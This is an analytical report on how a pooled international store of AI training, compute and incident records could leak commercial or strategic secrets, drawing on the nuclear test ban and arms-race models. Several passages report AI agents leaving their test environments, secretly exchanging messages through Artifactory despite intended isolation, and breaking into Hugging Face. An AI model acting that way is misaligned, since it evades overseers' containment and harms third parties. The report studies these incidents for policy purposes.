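# Confidentiality and Security of Pooled International AI Monitoring Data

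## What would a shared store of AI monitoring data hold, and who would use it?

Companies and governments build large AI models through training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while a model learns from data. Some proposals for international AI governance would have countries report to an international body on these runs, the chips they require, and the accidents AI systems cause. The body would keep these reports, called monitoring data, in a pooled store for many states to use. The body's permanent staff, the secretariat, would run the store. Most of the data would come from developers, the companies and public bodies that train models.

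No shared store of AI monitoring data exists, so evidence about its safety has to come from similar cases. Its designers would have to decide which records to include, who may read them, in how much detail and how soon. A careless design could reveal a developer's commercial secrets to its competitors or help a rival state plan its own AI programme. A very secretive design might produce findings that no government believes.

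### The calls of November 2026

Two political initiatives in November 2026 moved towards sharing, but neither created a shared store. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Its signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning. The text, which appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers the timely sharing of information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" between companies and governments, among governments and among companies. It is much weaker on how to organise this sharing, as the signatories see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations and to create a public repository.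 The repository is the closest the text comes to a pooled store, and it avoids the confidentiality problem by leaving out sensitive findings.

The Dutch version of the Paris Call lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, and two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Stanciuc found that the United States, China, Google and Meta were missing, and a store without American and Chinese records would not serve most of its purpose.

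On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by calling for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year and argued that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to continue the effort.

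Neither the Paris text nor the list of elements in Guterres's framework includes a register of training runs or chips. Politicians are asking mainly for test results and news of incidents, while the more ambitious ideas come from researchers.

### How the nuclear test ban pools its data

The International Monitoring System of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest working example of rival states pooling their monitoring data. The treaty has not entered into force, but a preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the system. The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and more than 90 percent of these are operating, according to CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime*. The stations measure shocks in the ground (seismic), sound in the oceans (hydroacoustic), sound too low for humans to hear (infrasound), and radioactive particles and gases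 in the air (radionuclide). The system detected every nuclear test that North Korea has declared.

CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes how stations send their readings to Vienna over a dedicated network, with digital signatures and time stamps that expose tampering. Computers there detect signals at each station, then group signals from different stations that belong to the same event. One hour after an event, member states receive a first automatic list, based on data from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. A list at four hours adds infrasound data and any readings the centre has requested from auxiliary seismic stations, and another at six hours adds any data that has arrived since. Analysts review the results and issue a bulletin within two days. Shock and sound waves can show where an explosion happened but not whether it was nuclear, so the centre also looks for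 radioactive traces. These may take days or weeks to drift to a station, and analysts use weather models to estimate where they came from.

Member states, not the staff in Vienna, judge whether a state has tested a bomb, and for this they get the raw readings as well as the bulletins. The treaty provides all parties with "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to everything in the archive (CTBTO, 2023). A government that distrusts the analysts can redo the analysis, and the CTBTO supplies software and training to countries that could not otherwise do so. Host states own and operate the stations, so in practice they can stop sending data.

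### Why AI data is different

A seismometer in one country can detect an explosion in another whether or not anyone there reports it. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper about coordinating geoengineering, contrasts this direct observation with most of the other international regimes it examines, in which inspectors or auditors check figures that governments have reported about themselves. AI monitoring would also mostly have to start from reports, because no instrument outside a data centre directly counts the calculations in a training run. They are recorded in the developer's own logs, which the developer keeps to run its business.

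This contrast has exceptions on both sides. A small part of the test ban's data is self-declared. States may notify the CTBTO of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, so that nobody mistakes a mining blast for a nuclear test. Outsiders can also detect some signs of AI activity without a developer's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) discusses remote sensing, energy monitoring and customs data on the movement of key components. Methods like these can probably show that a large data centre exists and roughly how much power it draws, but they are much less likely to show what its chips are computing. Inspectors could find out more, but anything they collect inside a company's building is also information about that company.

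Under the test ban treaty, a state may prevent the disclosure of confidential information "not related to this Treaty", and the duty to protect confidential facts about civil and military activities overrides the duty to share data (CTBTO). This is workable because the treaty mostly needs different information from what states want to hide. A record of a ground tremor, for example, reveals little about a mine's finances or an army's equipment.

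With AI, the information needed to verify an agreement is often also commercially secret. Verifying an international limit on training would most likely require checking compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. A developer's compute figure also reveals something about what it is building and how much it is spending. A confidentiality clause that covered only secrets unrelated to verification would not protect that figure.

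### Three kinds of record

Proposals would collect different data, but most of it concerns training runs, computing capacity or incidents. The sample records below, including the names, are invented.

For training runs, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that a regime should attest to the total compute, the class of architecture, the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns), the completion of safety evaluations before release, and any declared limits on deployment. Compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. With a few practical details added, a training-run record might look like this:

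> Developer: Fenwold. Site: Eastmoor data centre, Country P. Dates: 2 March to 9 June 2027. Hardware: 12,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Total compute: 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Parameters: 400 billion. Safety evaluation: complete.

How many of these a store would hold depends on the compute thresholds in the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty much stricter than anything governments are discussing, would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and ban anything larger. Fenwold's run is about forty times that upper limit. Some real models also exceed it, by smaller margins. The paper estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. It finds no political will yet for the full agreement and proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, and a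 pooled store would roughly fit at that stage. The paper could give confident compute estimates for only some existing models because so little of the data is public. A store would fill that gap, which some developers may not want.

Records of computing capacity describe what a country or company could train, whether or not it has done so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts with the number and type of chips in a data centre, which inspectors can confirm through visits and continuous monitoring. Sites too weak for a large training run could then drop out of further checks. The trouble is that developers may learn to combine many small clusters for one run, in which case the small sites have to stay on the books. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would cast the net wider still, with identity checks on cloud customers, tracking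 of critical components, tamper-resistant reporting from the chips themselves and physical audits. A capacity record might read:

> Operator: Marrick Cloud. Site: Eastmoor data centre, Country P. Chips: 40,000, of two types. Power: 60 megawatts. Change since last quarter: 9,000 chips added. Largest customer: Fenwold, 12,000 chips. Last inspection: 14 January 2027.

Incident records have the least settled form. The Paris Call's signatories speak of aligning their classifications, so a common one evidently does not exist yet. They also want to hear about precursor signals of serious harm, and Guterres wants near misses, so a store would include events that caused no damage and that nobody outside the developer would otherwise have noticed. For example:

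> Reporter: Fenwold. Date: 21 July 2027. System: unreleased model in internal testing. Event: during a security test the model left its test environment and read files on a supplier's server. Cause: a flaw in the supplier's access software, not yet fixed. Known harm: none.

Timing matters far more for warnings about open flaws than for the other records. A government could probably learn most of what it needs from a training-run record that arrives some months late, but a warning is most useful in the first hours, when it would also be most useful to an attacker.

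### Who would want to read it

In the simplest design, the secretariat sees everything. Its staff would check that records are complete and agree with one another. For instance, Fenwold reported that its run used 12,000 chips at Eastmoor, which matches Marrick Cloud's record of Fenwold's chip use there.

Member states would want enough detail to judge for themselves whether others are keeping to the rules, as they do under the test ban. The test ban spreads the burden fairly evenly, since every party has the same right to verify and the same obligation to accept verification, but an AI store would not. Guterres said in Bridgetown that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the capacity to weaponise AI. allAfrica also reports him saying that 111 countries at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. A few states would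 supply most of the sensitive records, while many others would supply few and read them all. Some of these readers would need help interpreting the records, and some would be building competing AI industries.

Developers would use the store as well as contribute to it. A company running the same supplier's software as Fenwold would badly want the incident record, but would have no good claim to the rest. Researchers would want long series on compute and incidents. The test ban body, CTBTO, requires researchers to sign a contract before it gives them the data it collects. The public has an interest in knowing whether anyone is checking the companies at all, and totals and summaries may be enough for that.

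### Theft, misuse and inference

The most obvious danger is theft, in which an unauthorized party, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, breaks in and copies the records. Each developer already runs this risk on its own computers, but if the records were pooled, one successful intrusion would give the thief every developer's records at once, along with a list of unfixed flaws.

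Someone with permission to read the data can still misuse it. Suppose an official in Country Q is allowed to read Marrick Cloud's record to check a limit on compute, and then tells a company at home how many chips Fenwold rents. Encryption would not prevent this, since the official was supposed to be able to read the record, and the visit would look ordinary in the secretariat's logs. The test ban treaty addresses such misuse by making each state responsible for its own use of the data. That may be enough for seismic readings, but it seems weak for information that a competitor would pay for.

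Inference is harder to detect, because everyone involved may follow the rules. A reader uses properly released data to work out something the store has not released. For example, Fenwold's training-run record doesn't state how efficiently its software uses the chips. But 12,000 chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 100 days could perform at most about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the record gives a total of 4.1 × 10²⁵, so Fenwold got about 40 percent of the rated speed. The incident record places an unreleased Fenwold model in internal testing six weeks after the run ended, so a competitor who reads both records can guess that a new product is coming. Publishing only national totals would not necessarily help, because if Fenwold is the only large developer in Country P, the country's total is Fenwold's own figure.

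## Which records would reveal commercial secrets?

Some of Fenwold's records would be much more useful to a competitor than others. Some fields contain facts that satellite photos or press releases already show. Others seem unimportant on their own but become revealing when combined.

### What each field gives away

The site is the least secret detail, because nobody can hide a 60-megawatt building and outsiders already estimate the capacity of large data centres. The overall scale of spending is also known. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the compute commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, at $895 billion and $750 billion respectively. Outsiders usually can't see how a company divides its capacity, so the line to protect in Marrick Cloud's record is the one showing that its largest customer, Fenwold, rents 12,000 of the 40,000 chips at Eastmoor.

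The number of chips and the run's dates are enough to estimate its cost. Running 12,000 chips for 100 days takes 28.8 million chip-hours, so at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour the run cost Fenwold about $58 million. A rival could use that estimate to judge how low Fenwold can set its prices. The chip type shows which supplier Fenwold depends on and whether it has the newest generation.

Dates are sensitive mostly during the few months when a competitor who sees a new product coming can still bring its own launch forward. After the product launches, they have almost no commercial value.

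The record also reveals Fenwold's utilisation, which was 40 percent of the chips' rated speed during its run. A rival that gets only 30 percent from the same chips would learn that Fenwold gets a third more work out of each one, but not how.

The sample record also omits interruptions, but inspectors checking chip-hours against the reported total would probably ask when the chips stood idle. A log of interruptions could be among the most sensitive items in the store. Frequent short stops point to faulty hardware or immature software, and a long stop followed by a fresh start suggests a failed run, which few companies would announce. In a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) called it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Even if that is right,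 outsiders needed time to piece it together, whereas a log of interruptions might have revealed it to every reader of the store within weeks.

A rival would learn almost nothing from the entry "Safety evaluation: complete". It would learn more from scores, especially those of unreleased models, and removing the models' names may not help much. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a graph of Anthropic models that included several without names. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them shared dates with public models and guessed they were other versions of the same pretrained model. dprkay thought a third looked like one of Anthropic's Mythos models because of its timing and high score. These are only guesses, but dprkay made them from little more than a date and a score for each model.

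### From compute to model size

An international limit on training would need total compute more than any other field, and a competitor can try to work out the size of a model from it. Suppose a record lists 50,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which ran at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

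A common approximation of this total is C = 6ND, where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software corrects the model.

One equation can't determine two unknowns, so the competitor has to assume a ratio of tokens to parameters. A well-known rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives D = 20N, C = 120N² and N = √(C/120). The result is about 1.1 trillion parameters and 23 trillion tokens. A competitor would like to know the number of parameters because it largely determines what a model costs to run.

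The estimate can be wrong, though, because developers don't have to follow the rule of thumb. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 tokens for each of its 72 billion parameters.

Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which processes each token with only some of the parameters. N in the formula is the number of these active parameters, so the whole model may be many times larger.

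Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. It can use a lot of compute, much of it to generate the attempts, and C = 6ND doesn't describe that well. The table shows how much the answer changes for the same 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The one-tenth and one-half figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens |
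|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter, all parameters active | 1.1 trillion | 23 trillion |
| 250 tokens per parameter, all parameters active | 320 billion | 80 trillion |
| 20 tokens per active parameter, one-tenth active | 11 trillion | 23 trillion |
| Half the compute goes to reinforcement learning, otherwise as in the first row | 800 billion | 16 trillion |

The largest of these models has more than thirty times as many parameters as the smallest, so total compute alone is a poor guide to what a company has built. But a store might also hold the number of parameters and the class of architecture, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* would have developers attest to. Those two fields remove much of the guesswork. Fenwold's record lists 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 400 billion parameters. If all the parameters are active and reinforcement learning took little of the compute, Fenwold used about 17 trillion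 tokens, or 43 per parameter. The competitor can calculate this without assuming a ratio of tokens to parameters. A store used only to check a compute limit could leave both fields out.

### Published figures and what outsiders made of them

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which showed how much readers can infer from a few numbers. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better.

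Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026), in the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the record to calculate how quickly OpenAI was improving. OpenAI had published figures for 13 models. They plotted loss against release date, left OpenAI's internal model out of the calculation and fitted a line with one bend. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

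Another reader, gw, used the labels on the same chart to guess that five or six months separated GPT-6.2 Astra from an earlier model known as Spud. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw little difference in the chart between the loss of GPT-4 and that of GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come from later stages of training. Both inferences are uncertain. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz raises the possibility that it did not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

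In 2024, a rival would have paid well to know that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but by late 2026 this was mostly of historical interest. gw complained that public information already explained most of the acceleration that METR had found.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days after that post, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while noting that developers rarely share such data.

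Both companies chose what to reveal, and loss misses much of what determines a model's capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Rivals also can't test their own models on OpenAI's private code, so they can see OpenAI's trend but can't easily tell how far ahead or behind they are.

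Developers don't agree on what to keep secret. In June 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) published charts showing how the scores of its model MAI-Thinking-1 rose during reinforcement learning, the stage that the loss curves leave out. Outsiders can sometimes work out details of a model by testing it. The programmer Simon Willison describes an experiment in which seven GPT models reported the same token count, which suggests that GPT-6 splits text the same way as GPT-5, though OpenAI had not confirmed this.

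Anthropic was much more guarded a month before it published its loss curve. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that the full version contained Anthropic's loss figures. If he is right, Anthropic published in December some of what it had withheld in November, and what it considers secret can change quickly.

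### Taking the name off an incident report

A store could publish incident records without the developer's name, so that other companies learn from the accident without embarrassing the one that reported it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which studied an attack in July 2026, suggests that this would often fail. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, a system from which they downloaded software. About 700 joined the attack, breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

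The published report names OpenAI throughout. To hide the developer, an editor would have to delete that name and also the mention of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because it identifies the developer. The text would still contain the victim's name and the dates.

On 16 July those two facts would not have identified anyone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system, and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company had not determined which model was behind it. By 28 July OpenAI had said publicly that its models were involved, so anyone could then have recovered the name with a web search. An editor who removes a name can't know what others will publish later.

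A vaguer record would be harder to trace to one developer. The Decoder reports that agents at Anthropic have also escaped their test environments and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A record such as "Agents left a test environment and reached another company's systems" could therefore describe several developers, but it would be nearly useless to anyone trying to prevent the next attack.

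According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Every other company that uses Artifactory needs to know about the flaw. Many companies use the product, so naming it in a warning doesn't reveal who reported the flaw. The store could warn them immediately and withhold the other details of the incident.

The rest of the account can contain commercial secrets even when everyone knows which company it concerns. Competitors learned from this one that OpenAI had a highly capable, unreleased research model, and from an update by OpenAI (2026) that the company had never intended to sell it. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some figures and allowed no more than thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company had over a hundred.

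It also removed part of one agent's name, which the investigators replaced with "[big]". Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, mentions that this agent had a larger budget than the agent whose work it took over, so a reader can guess what sort of word is missing.

These cuts did the investigation little harm. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, the company removed most of the best evidence. Two cases don't prove much, but it makes sense that a developer can describe what its agents did wrong without revealing how it trains them. It is much harder to show how fast its research is moving without revealing something about the research.

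### How strong is the case for secrecy?

Developers mainly worry that their data would help rivals catch up, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. This is less of a concern for data that is already largely public, such as sites, overall spending and the size of models whose parameters anyone can download. Much less is public about failed runs, utilisation and the compute behind closed models. Rivals could also rely more on records that inspectors have checked than on rumours. gw's forum comment about OpenAI's two bad years may well be right, but a competitor would hesitate to invest billions of dollars on the strength of it.

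Critics can also say that the data goes out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis scores GPT-4o at 95.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which appeared about seven months later, at 94.1. A secret that protects a seven-month lead isn't worth much after a year, but it may be worth a great deal during those seven months. This supports releasing records late rather than letting competitors see them at once.

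The best reply is that the numbers are of little use without the methods behind them. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient over that period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about sixteen million times less than the run in the worked example, so the exact ratio may not hold for the biggest models. But if it is even roughly right, Fenwold's most valuable asset is its knowledge of which 17 trillion tokens to use, which a training-run record does not include.

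The numbers can reveal commercial secrets. A company can save a lot of money just by learning that an expensive approach worked for somebody else. If one record shows that Fenwold finished a very large run, and a later one shows that it immediately started another of the same kind, rivals can guess that the first worked.

The reply also fails if the rules require more than counting compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a limit based on pretraining loss and find that developers could cheat. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would get an infinitely bad score but could still be extremely capable. That trick is easy to spot, but auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets to catch subtler ones, and those are what a competitor would most like to steal. A compute limit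 would miss improvements in efficiency, but inspectors can check it with chip counts and running times, so the store would hold far less worth stealing.

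## Would the data help a rival state plan its own AI programme?

A rival government could use Fenwold's records to plan a national AI programme or to sabotage someone else's. This could do far more damage than the lost sales that would result if a company used the records to win customers.

### Four uses for the data

The simplest way a rival state could use the data is to set a budget. If Country Q's government reads that Country P's data centres hold 400,000 advanced chips and added 90,000 last quarter, it can estimate what it would have to spend to keep up. National totals are enough for this, so removing the companies' names would not prevent it.

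Q would need more detailed data to copy P's technical direction. It would not get the training data or the code, but it could guess which approaches had worked from the runs that P's developers repeated, as a commercial rival could.

Q might also want to use P's records to time a surge, a short period in which it puts most of its chips into one project to get ahead. A good time would be when P's big runs have just ended and its next chips have not arrived. P can read Q's records too, and the surge will show up in them if Q reports honestly. But if reports are quarterly, P might find out too late to respond.

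The most dangerous use of the data is finding sites to spy on or sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a state might stop a rival's AI project. Insiders could tamper with the training data, hackers could quietly make a training run go badly, and more open attacks could hit the cooling systems or a nearby power plant. As a last resort, a state could fire missiles at the data centre. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim of a subtle attack might not notice it. A saboteur would learn from Fenwold's sample records which building to attack, on which dates, and that a supplier's software has an unfixed flaw.

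### What rivals can already find out

Much of this information is available without a store. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research organisation estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites need cooling equipment outside, and analysts can count the fans in a photograph. At one building of Google's Omaha data centre, Epoch's analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each. Their model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated.

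Epoch's estimates of the power available to a site's computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If the 60 megawatts at Eastmoor were such an estimate, the true figure would probably be between 43 and 84 megawatts.

The method misses a lot, though. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated its coverage at 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. It may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, so it could easily miss Eastmoor. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook one type of cooling for another and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognised as unrealistic for the building's size.

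Most of the sites Epoch AI tracks are American, and American local governments often put permits online. Outsiders can also estimate the size of Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts one in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

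Estimates of how much compute went into a particular model are much less precise. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts them into three grades, with 90 percent intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The widest interval typically applies when a developer has revealed neither its hardware nor its training time. For a run like Fenwold's, it would run from 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A training-run record would replace this nearly thousandfold range with a single figure.

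Epoch also often can't tell who uses a data centre, or how much of it they use. A saboteur needs that information to stop a particular project rather than cause general damage.

A government has other sources. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that SemiAnalysis sells companies its own data-centre model, which also relies on satellite images. Governments also have spies, though it is hard to know how much they find out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like identity checks on customers, and expresses only a hope that Washington has a credible secret estimate.

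A well-informed rival would probably learn little from the pooled data about large buildings or overall spending. It would learn more about small sites and the compute behind closed models, and most about who is running what, where and when. Outsiders already have better documents on American sites than on Chinese ones, so China would probably reveal more new information than the United States by joining.

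### When no level of monitoring is acceptable

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could arm secretly and another wants to make sure that it doesn't. Monitoring has to be good enough that cheating doesn't pay. If we leave out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the condition is:

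[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheat is after succeeding than after being caught, and k is what the cheat gives up by trying. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or a war. The cheat's reward for complying is its share of S, so the reward can be at most S.

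With invented values of S = 1, G = 5 and k = 0.05, monitoring has to detect a secret effort at least 39 percent of the time if the effort has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period. If the chance is 20 percent, the minimum rises to 94 percent. The other side therefore has to watch a state more closely if cheating could give that state a decisive advantage sooner.

There is also a maximum safe level of monitoring, because monitoring reveals things that would help the monitoring state in a conflict. Beyond some point, that state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. Suppose that point is reached when monitoring can detect 60 percent of secret efforts. Any level between 39 and 60 percent would then work in the slower case, but no level would work in the faster case, where the minimum is 94 percent. **No level of monitoring is acceptable when deterring cheating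 requires more than is safe to allow.** The two states can then agree only if they can detect cheating well enough without each other's help.

Monitoring AI probably requires a lot of inspection. The same chips can run a chatbot or train a military system, and Coe and Vaynman expect that a capability which closely resembles civilian ones will need more intrusive inspection. How much inspection a state will tolerate depends on what other secrets it keeps in the same place. They expect less trouble where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. That describes many American data centres fairly well, but it would fit much less well if military or intelligence agencies used the same buildings. States would tolerate even less inspection if the data were pooled, because each would have to consider what the most hostile party with access might do with it.

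Their account of Iraq shows what can happen when the two limits conflict. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. A state that refuses to fill in its AI records might likewise be hiding how little it has.

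The great powers managed to limit large warships in that period because each could check the others' shipbuilding through espionage. By the same logic, rivals should find it easier to limit the number of very large data centres than to limit what the chips inside them compute.

### Does knowing more make a race safer?

Even without an attack, information about a rival could change how carefully a state develops AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AI causes no disaster equals its safety level.

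A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
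| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, the danger is greatest when the teams know each other's capabilities. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If a capable team doesn't know how close its rival is, it assumes that it is probably winning and can be careful without losing its lead.

The second row shows the opposite. Both teams have so little capability that they take risks with safety if they know only their own, whereas a leader that can see it is clearly ahead takes somewhat more care. In this model, it is always safest if teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but a confidentiality rule can't stop a team from knowing its own.

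The model has no luck in it, since the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability:

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 60 percent when m is 2, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20.

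In the paper's main example, enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44. Knowing each other's capabilities makes the two states safer than knowing only their own when m is below 6, and less safe when m is above 6. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals that know each other's capabilities have little reason to do it.

Two historical cases illustrate the model. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable shared figures might have prevented some of that build-up. In the second case, information sped up a programme. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that a close rival had got ahead, and the American satellite programme accelerated.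 These cases make the mechanism plausible but can't show how often it operates.

It is hard to say which case AI resembles. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably think a lead is decisive when they expect fast progress. METR's finding that OpenAI's pretraining has sped up would encourage that belief, which makes openness look more dangerous. But if computing capacity matters most and China is as far behind as the comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 suggests, openness might calm both sides. That comparison covers only one pair of buildings, so it is weak evidence of how far behind China is.

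Both models also leave out an important possibility, that a state could copy what it learns about its rival. They treat capability as fixed, so the state can change only its precautions. A data store that helped the lagging state catch up would narrow the gap between the two, and in the models, states that can observe each other face the most danger when that gap is small. The store would also show mostly compute, so states using it could misjudge a rival's real capability.

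### Could visibility keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about visibility. They argue that if one state tried to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), its rivals would feel threatened whether that state kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected sabotage would have little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

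This kind of deterrence is dangerous if states rely only on their spies, because a government might mistake a data centre serving chatbots for one training a superintelligence, and attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they can tell the two apart. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was creating dangerous new models. A pooled store could also help by showing that most of a rival's chips were doing ordinary work.

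However, their scheme also needs AI projects to remain easy to sabotage. They propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres and that they improve their cyberattacks, so that they don't have to use missiles. A store that listed sites and dates would suit this plan well, but few governments would want to give their rivals information that could be used to attack their own sites.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also regards deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. The exact location of a training run would then matter even more.

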